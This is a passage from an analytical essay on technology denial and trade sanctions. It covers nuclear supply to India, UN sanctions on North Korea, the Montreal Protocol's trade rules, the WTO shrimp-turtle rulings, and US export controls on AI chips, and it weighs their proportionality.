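The burden fell mainly on India's power stations. After Canada left, India had to finish the second reactor at its Rajasthan plant largely on its own, and the reactor started commercial operation more than seven years after the first. Fuel shortages later became a bigger problem. According to the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, the state company that runs the reactors, they produced 90% of their possible output in 2002–03 but only 50% in 2008–09, when uranium was short. At 80%, India's nuclear capacity of about 4,100 megawatts would have produced roughly 11 billion more kilowatt-hours that year, or about 1.5% of the country's electricity.

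Denial caused only part of that loss, since India had uranium in the ground and was slow to mine it. Some suppliers also continued to sell. France, China and Russia supplied fuel at different times for the American-built reactors at Tarapur after the United States stopped.

Limits on scientific contact were less systematic, but they covered activities less closely connected to weapons. After India tested five more devices in May 1998, the United States refused a visa to R. Chidambaram, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, for a crystallography meeting. He bore some responsibility for the weapons, having helped design them. But he already knew how to build a bomb, and it is difficult to see what keeping him away from other crystallographers could have prevented.

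Denial did not stop India's weapons programme. In 1985 India started up Dhruva, a research reactor it had built itself, which became its main source of plutonium for weapons. It is harder to say whether denial slowed the programme, because politics explains at least part of the 24-year gap between India's first and second rounds of tests. In 1995, India called off a test after American satellites detected the preparations and Washington protested.

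A shortage of uranium is more likely to have limited India's weapons programme. India could not import fuel, so its power reactors and weapons programme had to share a small domestic supply. Nobody outside the Indian government knows how many weapons the shortage prevented, if any.

### The exemption of 2008

In 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Singh agreed to resume nuclear trade, and the United States spent three years persuading other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to allow it. The group decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the change. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* describes "three days of U.S. prodding" before the last opponents gave in on 6 September 2008.

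The decision itself, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), takes note of seven commitments that India had made voluntarily:

- to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and declare the civilian ones to the IAEA;
- to put the civilian facilities under a safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's board had approved that August;
- to sign an Additional Protocol for those facilities, which gives inspectors wider access;
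- to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lack it, because both can produce material for bombs;
- to run an effective system of export controls;
- to follow the group's own export lists and guidelines;
- to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty ending the production of material for weapons.

In exchange, suppliers could sell India nuclear and dual-use goods for peaceful use in inspected civilian facilities. They had to notify one another of approved transfers of the most closely controlled items. The United States still barred exports of sensitive nuclear technology and heavy-water production technology unless it and India amended their agreement, according to Bush's letter to Congress, quoted by the Stimson Center, an American research institute.

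India kept its weapons and chose which facilities counted as civilian. Its separation plan would open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors by 2014. The Arms Control Association reported that many concerned suppliers considered the separation more symbolic than substantial. The separation does little to limit India's arsenal, but it makes imported goods harder to divert to bombs, which is the danger the suppliers would otherwise have created.

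The consequences of another Indian test were vaguer. The exemption lets any supplier call for consultations if circumstances require them. Carnegie Endowment (2008) pointed out that American law went further by requiring a cut-off of exports, which put American firms at a disadvantage. After a test, they would have to stop selling while their competitors waited for a meeting. A restriction that depends on several suppliers is weak if they have not agreed when to reimpose it.

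With imported fuel, India's reactors were running at about 80% of capacity again by 2012–13. Critics had feared that imports would also free India's own uranium for weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2009. The Indian Express' *India deploys active nuclear warheads* reports that SIPRI's estimate for January 2026 was about 190.

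That rise fits the critics' prediction. But Pakistan, which received no exemption, went from about 60 warheads to about 170 over the same years. The comparison is imperfect because China kept building reactors in Pakistan, which it said an older agreement covered. Even so, the similar growth suggests that the rivalry between India and Pakistan affected their arsenals more than the suppliers' rules did.

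### Discrimination, or a reward for refusing

India had long objected that the treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else. Shortly before the exemption, the Ministry of External Affairs' *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India on the Civil Nuclear Initiative* (2008) repeated India's support for the "universal, non-discriminatory and total elimination of nuclear weapons". When the suppliers agreed to the exemption, Singh's *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008) welcomed the end of India's isolation and of the "technology denial regime".

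The charge of discrimination has some force. China tested its first weapon in 1964 and India in 1974, but the danger of a bomb doesn't depend on whether its maker first tested one before or after the treaty's 1967 cutoff. In the terms used for the Chinatown quarantine, the ban on weapons is under-inclusive. The usual defence is that the treaty needed a fixed cutoff, because moving the date whenever another state tested would have encouraged more tests. This is a good reason, but it also makes the five states' promise to negotiate disarmament more important, because the cutoff gives them a permanent privilege if they never mean to disarm.

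Critics of the exemption also objected on grounds of fairness. Members such as South Africa, which dismantled six nuclear weapons before joining the treaty, had opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection to gain access to trade, while India got much the same access by opening only some. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that India was the only state outside the treaty to enjoy such a benefit. Kimball (2006), in *Legislative Options for Congress Regarding the Proposal for Full U.S.-Indian Nuclear Cooperation*, had told Congress that a sweeping exception for any country must bring exceptional security benefits, and he did not think this one did.

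The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) went further and called the exemption a violation of the treaty. That is doubtful, since Article III requires safeguards only on what suppliers sell. WILPF could have made a stronger case by citing the treaty's 1995 review conference, where the members agreed that new supply contracts should require inspection of all of a buyer's facilities. The members had promised one another to treat outsiders this way, and some of the states that relied on that promise were pressed to give it up.

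The 2008 exemption partly rewarded India for refusing to join the treaty, because a state that had signed in 1968 could not have kept its weapons and bought reactors too. But India had not broken a treaty it never joined, and in 2008 it gave up something it had previously withheld. The worse fault is that the exemption applied only to India. Suppliers could have published the seven commitments as conditions for any non-party, much as some environmental agreements treat outsiders who meet the standard as members. Pakistan or Israel would then have had a reason to accept the same inspections. Instead, other non-parties could conclude that they needed a powerful ally to get an exemption.

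### North Korea: from weapons parts to seafood

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced in 1993 that it would leave, suspended that decision and left in January 2003. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but some governments dispute that North Korea's withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

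The restrictions on North Korea had a different legal basis from those on India. Suppliers only declined to sell their own goods to India, whereas the Security Council used its power to bind every UN member, including states that wanted to trade with North Korea. As a UN member, North Korea had accepted the Council's authority in general, even though it rejected these particular orders.

Resolution 1718, which the Council adopted five days after the test, was fairly narrow. It covered weapons, weapons-related goods and luxuries, and the luxury ban was apparently aimed at the ruling elite. Later resolutions tightened the sanctions, and after the fourth nuclear test, in January 2016, the Council began to ban trade in whole sectors.

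| Resolution | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | heavy weapons; goods for nuclear, missile and other mass-destruction programmes; luxury goods; frozen assets of listed people and bodies |
| 2270 (March 2016) | exports of coal and iron, unless for people's livelihoods; exports of gold and rare earths |
| 2321 (November 2016) | a ceiling on coal exports; exports of copper, nickel, silver and zinc; most scientific cooperation |
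| 2371 (August 2017) | all exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 (September 2017) | textile exports; new permits for workers abroad; joint ventures; a ceiling on refined oil imports |
| 2397 (December 2017) | exports of farm products, machinery and wood; imports of machinery, vehicles and metals; a lower oil ceiling; the return of workers by the end of 2019 |

The restrictions on teaching and scientific cooperation widened in the same way. In Resolution 2270, the Security Council told states not to teach North Koreans subjects that could help the weapons programmes, such as advanced physics and nuclear engineering. Eight months later it added mechanical, electrical and industrial engineering, which a country also needs to run its water supply. It also suspended scientific cooperation with North Korea, except for medical exchanges. Other projects in the most sensitive fields needed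 approval from the Council's sanctions committee. In other fields, a project could also go ahead if the partner government judged it harmless and notified the committee.

These measures reduced legal trade. According to Chinese customs figures, imports from North Korea fell by 88% in 2018, and South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by about 4% that year.

### Aid and the arsenal

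In its 2017 resolutions, the Council declared that it did not intend to harm civilians, and it let its committee exempt humanitarian aid case by case. But the ban on machinery and metals covered many things that clinics and water projects need. Agencies had to list the goods and explain how they would ship them, and approvals at first lasted only six months. Banks were also reluctant to handle money for North Korea, even when the purpose was legal.

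Korea Peace Now, a coalition that campaigns for a peace treaty and opposes the sanctions, estimated in 2019 that delays and funding shortfalls in UN aid programmes may have led to 3,968 deaths in 2018, including 3,193 among children under five. The estimate is projected from the number of people the programmes failed to reach, not from recorded deaths. Donors may also have given less for reasons other than the sanctions. North Korea's government contributed to the hardship by spending heavily on weapons while people went hungry, and in 2020 it closed the border because of COVID-19. Foreign aid workers then left, which made later harm almost impossible to measure. The evidence shows that the sanctions obstructed aid, but not how many people died as a result.

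North Korea's nuclear arsenal has continued to grow. The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* gives SIPRI's estimate of 60 warheads in January 2026, up from 50 a year earlier, with enough material for at least 30 more. In September, The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reported a new plant with room for up to 28 cascades, the linked sets of centrifuges that enrich uranium. North Korea began building a further extension to the original Yongbyon plant that month, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The IAEA has to rely on satellite images and published material because North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009.

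North Korea might have had more warheads without the sanctions. Supporters of the sanctions can point to lost export earnings, but no one has shown how much the government cut weapons spending as a result, and it could have cut other spending instead.

### Enforcement in 2026

A UN panel of experts used to investigate violations of the sanctions on North Korea. In March 2024 Russia vetoed its renewal, and the panel closed the following month. The sanctions remain in force, and the committee that administers them still operates. It amended an entry on its sanctions list on 13 November 2026, according to a UN notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

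Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to fill the gap. In 2026 it focused mainly on the ban on North Korean workers. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were still working in at least 17 countries, almost seven years after the deadline for their return. They earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. About 10,000 new workers arrived in China between January 2025 and January 2026, and Russia disguised other workers as students.

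The wide range of these estimates suggests that the ban is hard to monitor from outside. The team relies on public sources and on its eleven member governments, all of which favour the sanctions. It warned 35 countries before publication and printed substantive replies, which is more notice than the British Treasury gave Bank Mellat. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* places nearly all the workers in China and Russia, which the other governments can least easily compel.

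The burden of a ban on these workers is also hard to assess. The MSMT estimates that a worker in Russia earns about $7,500 a year and that the government takes 80–90% of it. This leaves the worker $750 to $1,500, and sometimes leaves them in debt. A ban would take much more from the government than from the worker, which makes it one of the better-targeted economic measures, but some families would lose money they depend on.

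Workers are only one source of North Korea's income. In February 2025, according to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. That was roughly two to three times what the workers earned in the whole year, and no trade embargo could have prevented the theft.

Governments that support the sanctions continue to add to them. In October 2026 the European Union listed three more people and four organisations, and The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea* (2026) reports that ten other European states followed. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports that North Korea's foreign ministry responded to a joint statement by the monitoring countries and the EU by saying that sanctions would "never work". Talks do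 not seem close either. IBTimes UK's *Trump Wants Kim Jong Un Talks* notes that North Korea will not accept denuclearisation as the aim of negotiations, and Trump left Asia in November without meeting Kim Jong Un.

### How a list of parts became a list of exports

The Council extended its sanctions from nuclear components to seafood because North Korea's government can spend what it earns from squid on centrifuges. Squid is harmless in itself, unlike a centrifuge component. But once sanctions aim to deprive the government of money, every profitable export counts as support for the weapons programme, and the original list of banned goods no longer limits what the Council may restrict.

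Critics of India's exemption reasoned the same way about uranium. Imported fuel goes into an inspected reactor, but it frees domestic uranium that could be used in weapons. This version is more persuasive because uranium is scarce and directly useful for weapons. Without a limit, however, the argument would also rule out selling India coal, since coal power reduces the demand for uranium, and it would make food aid to North Korea suspect because the aid saves the government money.

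Those who want to ban an export should therefore estimate how much of the revenue reaches the weapons programme and how easily the government could replace it. The ban on workers might well pass the test, because the government takes most of their wages. A ban on textiles is harder to justify if much of the income supports factory workers and the government can replace its share through theft.

The same differences affect how the two restrictions fare under proportionality review. Denial to India was a suitable way to keep foreign supplies out of Indian bombs, as Canada's reactor had shown that a promise of peaceful use was not enough. But inspection of the supplied goods served that aim almost as well, so the extra condition of 1992 looks unnecessary. It makes more sense if the suppliers also wanted to keep treaty membership worth having. If states outside the treaty could buy the same goods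 with less inspection, members might wonder why they had accepted inspection of everything.

I would be wary of that second aim where the burden falls on people with no say in the decision, but India's burden was modest. Even if denial caused the whole shortfall in 2008–09, India could largely replace the lost electricity with coal, and its other trade continued. Suppliers also have more freedom to refuse a customer than to stop others from selling. Denying supplies to India passes the balancing step more easily than the necessity step.

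The North Korean measures do worse. The ban on weapons parts is easy to defend even if smugglers get some through, because it takes little from anyone outside the weapons programme. But the sectoral bans have not stopped the arsenal from growing, and China and Russia leave large gaps in them, while aid agencies obey the rules and wait for permits. Judge Costa asked why Sweden kept renewing Enhorn's detention while hardly looking for him, and one could ask something similar about a ban on North Korean workers abroad that the main host countries ignore.

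There were also less restrictive alternatives. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production at Yongbyon, with inspectors present, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze held back plutonium production for eight years, until the agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The agreement was imperfect, but no one has shown that the export bans achieved as much.

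At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, North Korea offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United States would lift the main sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Trump refused, partly because there were other enrichment sites. The offer suggests the broad sanctions had given the United States something to bargain with. But such pressure is useful only if the members are willing to ease sanctions in return for a partial concession, and they have not done so.

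The simplest alternative would be to keep every ban but make the exemptions for aid fast and general. A water pump for a clinic adds almost nothing to the arsenal, so delaying it fails the necessity step whether or not the embargo itself is justified.

Weighing the rest requires figures that nobody has. Suppose Korea Peace Now's estimate is right and the sanctions cause about 4,000 deaths a year, and suppose a nuclear war would kill a million people. The sanctions would then have to lower the yearly chance of war by more than 0.4 percentage points to prevent more deaths than they cause. They might do that by keeping the arsenal much smaller, but they could also raise the risk by making a nuclear-armed government more desperate. Supporters sometimes add that harsh treatment deters other states from leaving the treaty. That may be true, but most North Koreans pose no threat, and self-defence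 does not justify harming them to deter others.

The Council's arrangements for review are also defective. The panel's mandate expired every year unless the Council renewed it, while the sanctions continue until the Council votes to lift them. Any of the five permanent members can veto either decision, so Russia could end the monitoring alone and the United States can keep the bans in place alone, whatever the evidence about their effects, whereas even Enhorn had a hearing every six months. The Council could have kept the ban on weapons parts permanent and let each sectoral ban lapse unless members renewed it, though Russia or China would probably have used the first renewal vote to end the sectoral bans.

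## Trade with states outside an environmental agreement: the Montreal Protocol and the shrimp-turtle ruling

The Security Council first barred North Korea from buying weapons parts and later banned its seafood exports. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, also restricts trade with states that stay outside it. But its bans have covered only the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and closely related goods, and a state can avoid them without joining the treaty.

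Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and solvents, drift up to this ozone and destroy it. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) points out that these chemicals do the same damage wherever they escape. A holdout's emissions therefore harm everyone, and members gain nothing if a CFC factory closes at home and reopens in a country outside the agreement.

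The original treaty required developed members to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998, and gave developing members ten more years. Within five years, the members had agreed to phase out CFCs in developed countries by the end of 1995.

### Article 4, paragraph by paragraph

Article 4 governs trade with non-parties. The 1987 version, published by the UN Environment Programme as UNEP's *Article 4*, has eight paragraphs.

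| Paragraph | Rule in 1987 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Members ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties | Began in January 1990 |
| 2 | From 1993, developing members may not export the chemicals to non-parties | Later covered all members |
| 3 | Members list products containing the chemicals and ban their import from non-parties | List took effect in May 1992 |
| 4 | Members decide whether they can also ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them | Members decided in 1993 that they could not |
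| 5 | Members discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals | Still in the treaty |
| 6 | Members give no new subsidies, aid, credit or insurance to exports that would help non-parties make them | Still in the treaty |
| 7 | Paragraphs 5 and 6 do not cover equipment that contains, recycles or destroys the chemicals, or helps develop substitutes | Still in the treaty |
| 8 | Members may lift the import bans for a non-party that complies with the limits | Later covered exports too |

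The list under paragraph 3 covered six categories of products, including refrigerators, air conditioners for cars, fire extinguishers and most aerosols. Members never drew up similar lists for the chemicals they added later. By then the main producers had joined, and the chemicals were due to be phased out before a ban on the products could start.

Paragraph 4 could have covered many more goods, because manufacturers used CFCs to make products as varied as electronics and frozen food. In 1993 the treaty's expert panel on technology and economics reported that customs officers could find traces in some of these goods only at great expense, and would find none in others, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. The panel thought the cost far outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. The members accepted in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asked the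 panel to keep the question under review.

Paragraphs 5 to 7 amount to technology denial with an exception for safety. A member should not help a non-party build a CFC plant, but may sell it a machine that captures CFCs from old refrigerators. This exception is safer than a similar one for laboratory air filters would be, because a machine that destroys CFCs is of little use for making them.

The version now in force, also published as UNEP's *Article 4*, adds a rule that a state counts as a non-party only for the chemicals whose limits it has not accepted. Members ratify each amendment separately, so a state can accept some limits and not others. By 1997, 163 states had ratified the original treaty but only 72 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. The other 91 did not lose their trade in ordinary CFCs as a result.

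### The exemption for outsiders who comply

Paragraph 8 lets members trade with a non-party as they would with one another if a meeting of the members finds that the non-party fully complies with the limits and has submitted data to prove it. The treaty thus distinguishes refusing to join from refusing to limit the hazard, and only the second necessarily leads to a loss of trade.

Members have used the exemption repeatedly. In 1992, UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* granted it to Colombia, which had not yet joined. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*, from the same meeting, provisionally offered relief from the export bans to any non-party that reported its compliance with supporting data by the end of March 1993. A year later, UNEP's *Decision V/3* extended the relief for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, which had supplied the data and were still ratifying an amendment. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in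 compliance with the Protocol* lists later exemptions for countries including Belgium, Tajikistan and Kenya.

Colombia and the four countries of 1993 were slow to ratify but did not oppose ratification, so these decisions are weak evidence of how the members would treat a state that meant to stay out for good. Still, any state that met the rule's conditions could qualify, whereas the nuclear suppliers wrote their exemption for India alone.

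To qualify for the exemption, a non-party must also do more than behave safely. It must comply with Article 4, which means it has to stop trading in the chemicals with other non-parties. Otherwise it could buy CFCs from members and resell them to those states. But this requirement means that a state that wants nothing to do with the treaty has to help enforce it.

The ten-year delay applies only to developing countries that are parties, and paragraph 8 refers only to the main timetable. Read literally, it required a poor non-party to give up CFCs on the rich countries' schedule to keep its trade, while a poor party could go on using them for another decade. A poor country willing to accept limits was therefore still worse off if it refused to sign.

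### Did the trade bans bring states in?

According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, 46 countries initially ratified the Montreal Protocol, and ratification became universal in 2009. By 1997, the 24 states still outside it had a combined population of only about 120 million. It is harder to say how much the trade bans contributed to this growth in membership.

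South Korea is the best case for the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. It made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching to cost more than any aid it would get. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European buyers. South Korea joined in 1992.

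Many electronic goods were made with CFC solvents but contained no CFCs, so only the ban foreseen in paragraph 4 could have stopped them. The members gave up on that ban the year after Korea joined. They therefore could not have carried out part of the threat that seems to have persuaded Korea to join. A future holdout that knows this history might wait to see whether a similar threat is enforceable.

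Financial aid is the main rival explanation, and it fits India and China better. Both had huge domestic markets and could have made their own CFCs, so losing foreign trade worried them less. Very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990. That year the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. They set aside $160 million for 1991–93 and another $80 million for India and China, which had made clear they would not join without adequate help. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

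The OECD thinks the two measures worked together. The Fund brought in the largest developing countries, which left so small a market outside the treaty that nearly everyone else had reason to follow. Economists call such decisions strategic complements because each government that joins makes joining more attractive to the next. Wagner (2016) models the timing of ratification this way in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, though his model also allows the opposite, in which each new member makes it easier for the rest to stay out and enjoy the benefits.

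Statistical studies support the trade explanation only indirectly. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* compares 647 environmental treaties and finds that those with more trade restrictions tend to gain more members after entering into force. However, governments may write trade restrictions mainly into treaties they already expect to grow. The paper offers no new evidence about the Montreal Protocol, and it cites Beron and colleagues (2003), who dispute that trade provisions made the protocol more attractive.

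*Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) found that countries with more regional trade agreements ratified the Protocol's amendments faster, especially if those agreements had clauses on ozone. This suggests that governments ratify faster when trade is at stake. But the trade at stake was much broader than the trade Article 4 covered, so the result is weak evidence on whether a narrow ban would have been enough.

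Cheap substitutes are another explanation. DuPont, the largest American CFC producer, announced in October 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Many firms then found they didn't need a replacement chemical. Texas Instruments, for example, redesigned its production to avoid some cleaning of circuit boards and saved over $300,000 a year. As switching became cheaper, governments had less reason to refuse.

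The treaty was partly responsible for the substitutes, though. Dugoua (2021), who set out to measure how far the Protocol had prompted the research behind them, reports that production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. If firms developed the substitutes because they expected a worldwide phase-out, the trade bans may have contributed by showing manufacturers that no large market would remain outside the treaty.

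The trade bans probably mattered most for exporters such as Korea, and the Fund probably mattered most for India and China. Nobody has shown that either would have been enough alone. Payment also created a bad incentive. The OECD notes that some countries rapidly acquired new capacity to make the chemicals, which increased the compensation they could claim.

### Shrimp, turtles and the World Trade Organization

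The American ban on shrimp caught without protection for turtles was not based on a worldwide treaty. Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets, and the United States required its own trawlers to fit a turtle excluder device, a grid that guides turtles out through an opening. A 1989 law banned shrimp imports from countries without comparable protection, and in 1996 officials began to apply it worldwide. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

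WTO rules generally forbid import bans, but Article XX of the GATT, the WTO's main trade agreement, makes exceptions. One covers measures "relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources", provided that the government imposing them also restricts its own producers. Even then, it must not apply the measures in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail.

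In *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998), the WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, accepted that turtles were an exhaustible resource and that the American ban on certain shrimp imports related to conserving them. The United States lost because of the way it had applied the ban. Quimbee's *United States—Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products*, a summary for law students, explains that exporting countries had to adopt essentially the same programme as the American one. Officials did not ask whether another method might suit local conditions and protect turtles equally well.

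The United States even turned away shrimp caught with turtle excluder devices if it came from the waters of a country it had not certified. A captain could do everything an American captain did and still lose access to the American market because of his government's laws. San Francisco's health board made the same mistake in Chinatown, but customs officers could have checked how each shipment was caught far more easily than the board could have checked every resident.

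The judges also objected that the United States had negotiated a turtle convention with countries in the Americas but had made no comparable effort with the four that complained. The convention was evidence that an agreement was a realistic alternative to a ban. The United States had also given countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic three years to adapt, but the others only about four months. A country denied certification got no hearing, written reasons or appeal, much like Bank Mellat before the British Treasury's order took effect.

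The United States kept the law and changed its guidelines. A country could qualify with a programme comparable in effectiveness to the American one. Officials could also admit individual shipments of shrimp from countries that did not qualify, if the shrimp had been caught with turtle excluder devices. The United States also opened talks with governments around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia.

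Malaysia challenged the ban again, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could restrict imports. In the WTO's second *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* ruling (2001), the Appellate Body held that serious, good-faith efforts to reach an agreement were enough, because a duty to conclude one would have given every negotiating country a veto. Pruzin (2001) reported in International Trade Daily that the judges upheld an earlier finding that the ban was "provisionally justified" on conservation grounds.

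This seems a sensible compromise, since treaty members should have to talk to a holdout before restricting it, but the holdout should not be able to block them by refusing every offer. It is less clear what the rule would require of a government that negotiated with nobody, because the United States' fault in 1998 was largely that it treated some countries better than others. A government could also pretend to negotiate, although a tribunal can at least compare its offers and deadlines.

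The standard of comparable effectiveness resembles the Protocol's earlier approach, which limited how much of each chemical a country could produce and consume but let each government choose between taxes, quotas and bans. A state outside the Protocol could do the same and apply under paragraph 8. But tonnes of CFCs are easier to compare than turtle programmes. A country that keeps trawlers out of nesting areas may save as many turtles as one that requires excluders, but someone has to estimate the numbers, and in the shrimp case an official of the country imposing the ban did so.

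### How trade law tests necessity

The conservation exception requires only that a measure relate to conservation. Another exception in Article XX is stricter and covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". To apply it, WTO judges ask whether the government had a reasonably available alternative that would achieve its aim and restrict trade less. If it did, the measure was not necessary. This is the third step of proportionality review, applied to restrictions on trade.

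In 2001, for example, the Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos. Canada had argued that workers could use the material safely under controlled conditions. But France had decided to halt the spread of asbestos-related illness altogether, and controlled use did not count as an alternative because it would have left some risk. The judges let each government choose its own level of protection. This respects a country's right to be cautious, but it also raises Dawson's problem of the adjustable aim again.

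An alternative is not "reasonably available" if it exists only in theory or would impose an undue burden on the government that has to carry it out. Wilkinson gives people acting in self-defence similar latitude. In a 2005 case about American limits on internet gambling, the judges held that the complaining country has to name an alternative, and the defending government must then show why it is unsuitable. This comes close to Allen and Selgelid's view of the burden of proof.

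By 1997 no country had challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade bans at the WTO. If one had, paragraph 8 would have been among the members' best arguments. The complaining state could have argued that members should trade with any country that keeps the Protocol's limits, and the members could have replied that paragraph 8 already offered this.

### Measures that protect and measures that induce

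A protective trade measure reduces the danger even if the holdout never changes its policy, while an inducing measure works by giving the holdout a reason to join or comply. The same ban can do both, as Article 4 did, but showing each effect requires different evidence.

Korea's case shows that a trade restriction can still put pressure on a country after it has stopped protecting anyone. At Korea's 1989 level of production, a complete ban on exports to the country would have cut off roughly 64% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used. A year later the figure would have been 48%, and if Korea had become self-sufficient, the ban would have protected nobody. The threat to Korea's electronics exports would have remained just as strong, because it depended on what Korea wanted to sell.

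The import bans also protected the ozone layer by preventing firms from escaping the limits by moving their CFC plants to non-parties and shipping the output back. The OECD found very few documented cases of such moves, though wide membership also left firms with few non-parties to move to.

Other features of the treaty make sense only as inducements. China's consumption of the main CFCs and halons nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, and India's almost tripled. This was legal because both were members whose limits had not yet begun. A developing non-party with the same consumption would have lost its trade in these chemicals with members. If the only aim had been to restrict the hazard, the rule would have been badly under-inclusive. Members accepted this gap in exchange for a commitment to phase the chemicals out later, and because poorer countries had done little to cause the problem.

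The necessity step also depends on the ban's aim. The members compare a protective ban with other ways of keeping the chemicals out of the air, and a ban meant as an inducement with other ways of changing a government's mind. A ban on Korean cars might have changed the Korean government's mind as well as a ban on Korean refrigerators. The aim of inducement therefore does not require a ban to target goods connected with the hazard, but the drafters of Article 4 limited the bans to the chemicals, products connected with them and the means of making them.

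Payment was the obvious less restrictive alternative to the trade bans. It might have been enough if the Fund had covered every country's costs, but Korea expected it to fall short, and offering only payment would have given states more reason to build CFC plants before joining. The members could reasonably use both, leaving aside the moral question of how much pressure to join is acceptable. Using both also limited the burden, because the bans restricted fewer people as membership grew. The states still outside in 1997 had only about 2% of the world's population, and none was a significant producer or consumer of the chemicals.

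## United States export controls on AI chips

The countries that the United States has cut off from advanced AI chips are not holdouts, because there was no binding agreement limiting AI for them to refuse. China even signed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. But treaty members would probably restrict a holdout's computing power in much the same way, by setting a technical threshold, and the American rules show what can happen once a threshold is set.

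### What the thresholds measure

AI companies train and run their models on thousands of specialised chips, most of which come from the American company Nvidia. The first rules, in October 2022, required a licence to send China any chip that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials calculate the performance score, now called total processing performance (TPP), by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

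The rule applied only to chips that reached both the calculation-speed and data-transfer thresholds, so Nvidia could sell China the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-transfer threshold. It also began to count performance per square millimetre, so that buyers could not get the same power by combining many small chips. The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), addressed the machines that make chips in a companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

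Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored only about 2,400 but had fast memory, which suits it to running trained models. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

Under these rules, companies can still sell China most laptops, phones and ordinary processors without a licence. In that respect the controls are a fairly pure case of technology denial. A threshold is also easy to apply, since an exporter can look up a chip's score. But the exporter can't learn anything about the buyer from that score, and the same chip could help design a weapon or a drug.

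### From country tiers to rented computers

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) notes that the new rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, meaning the numbers a model learns in training. For chips, it sorted countries into three tiers:

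- Eighteen allies, including Japan and Britain, could buy almost freely.
- China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed cut off.
- Every other country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not count towards this cap, and approved data-centre companies could get more.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and it never enforced the caps.

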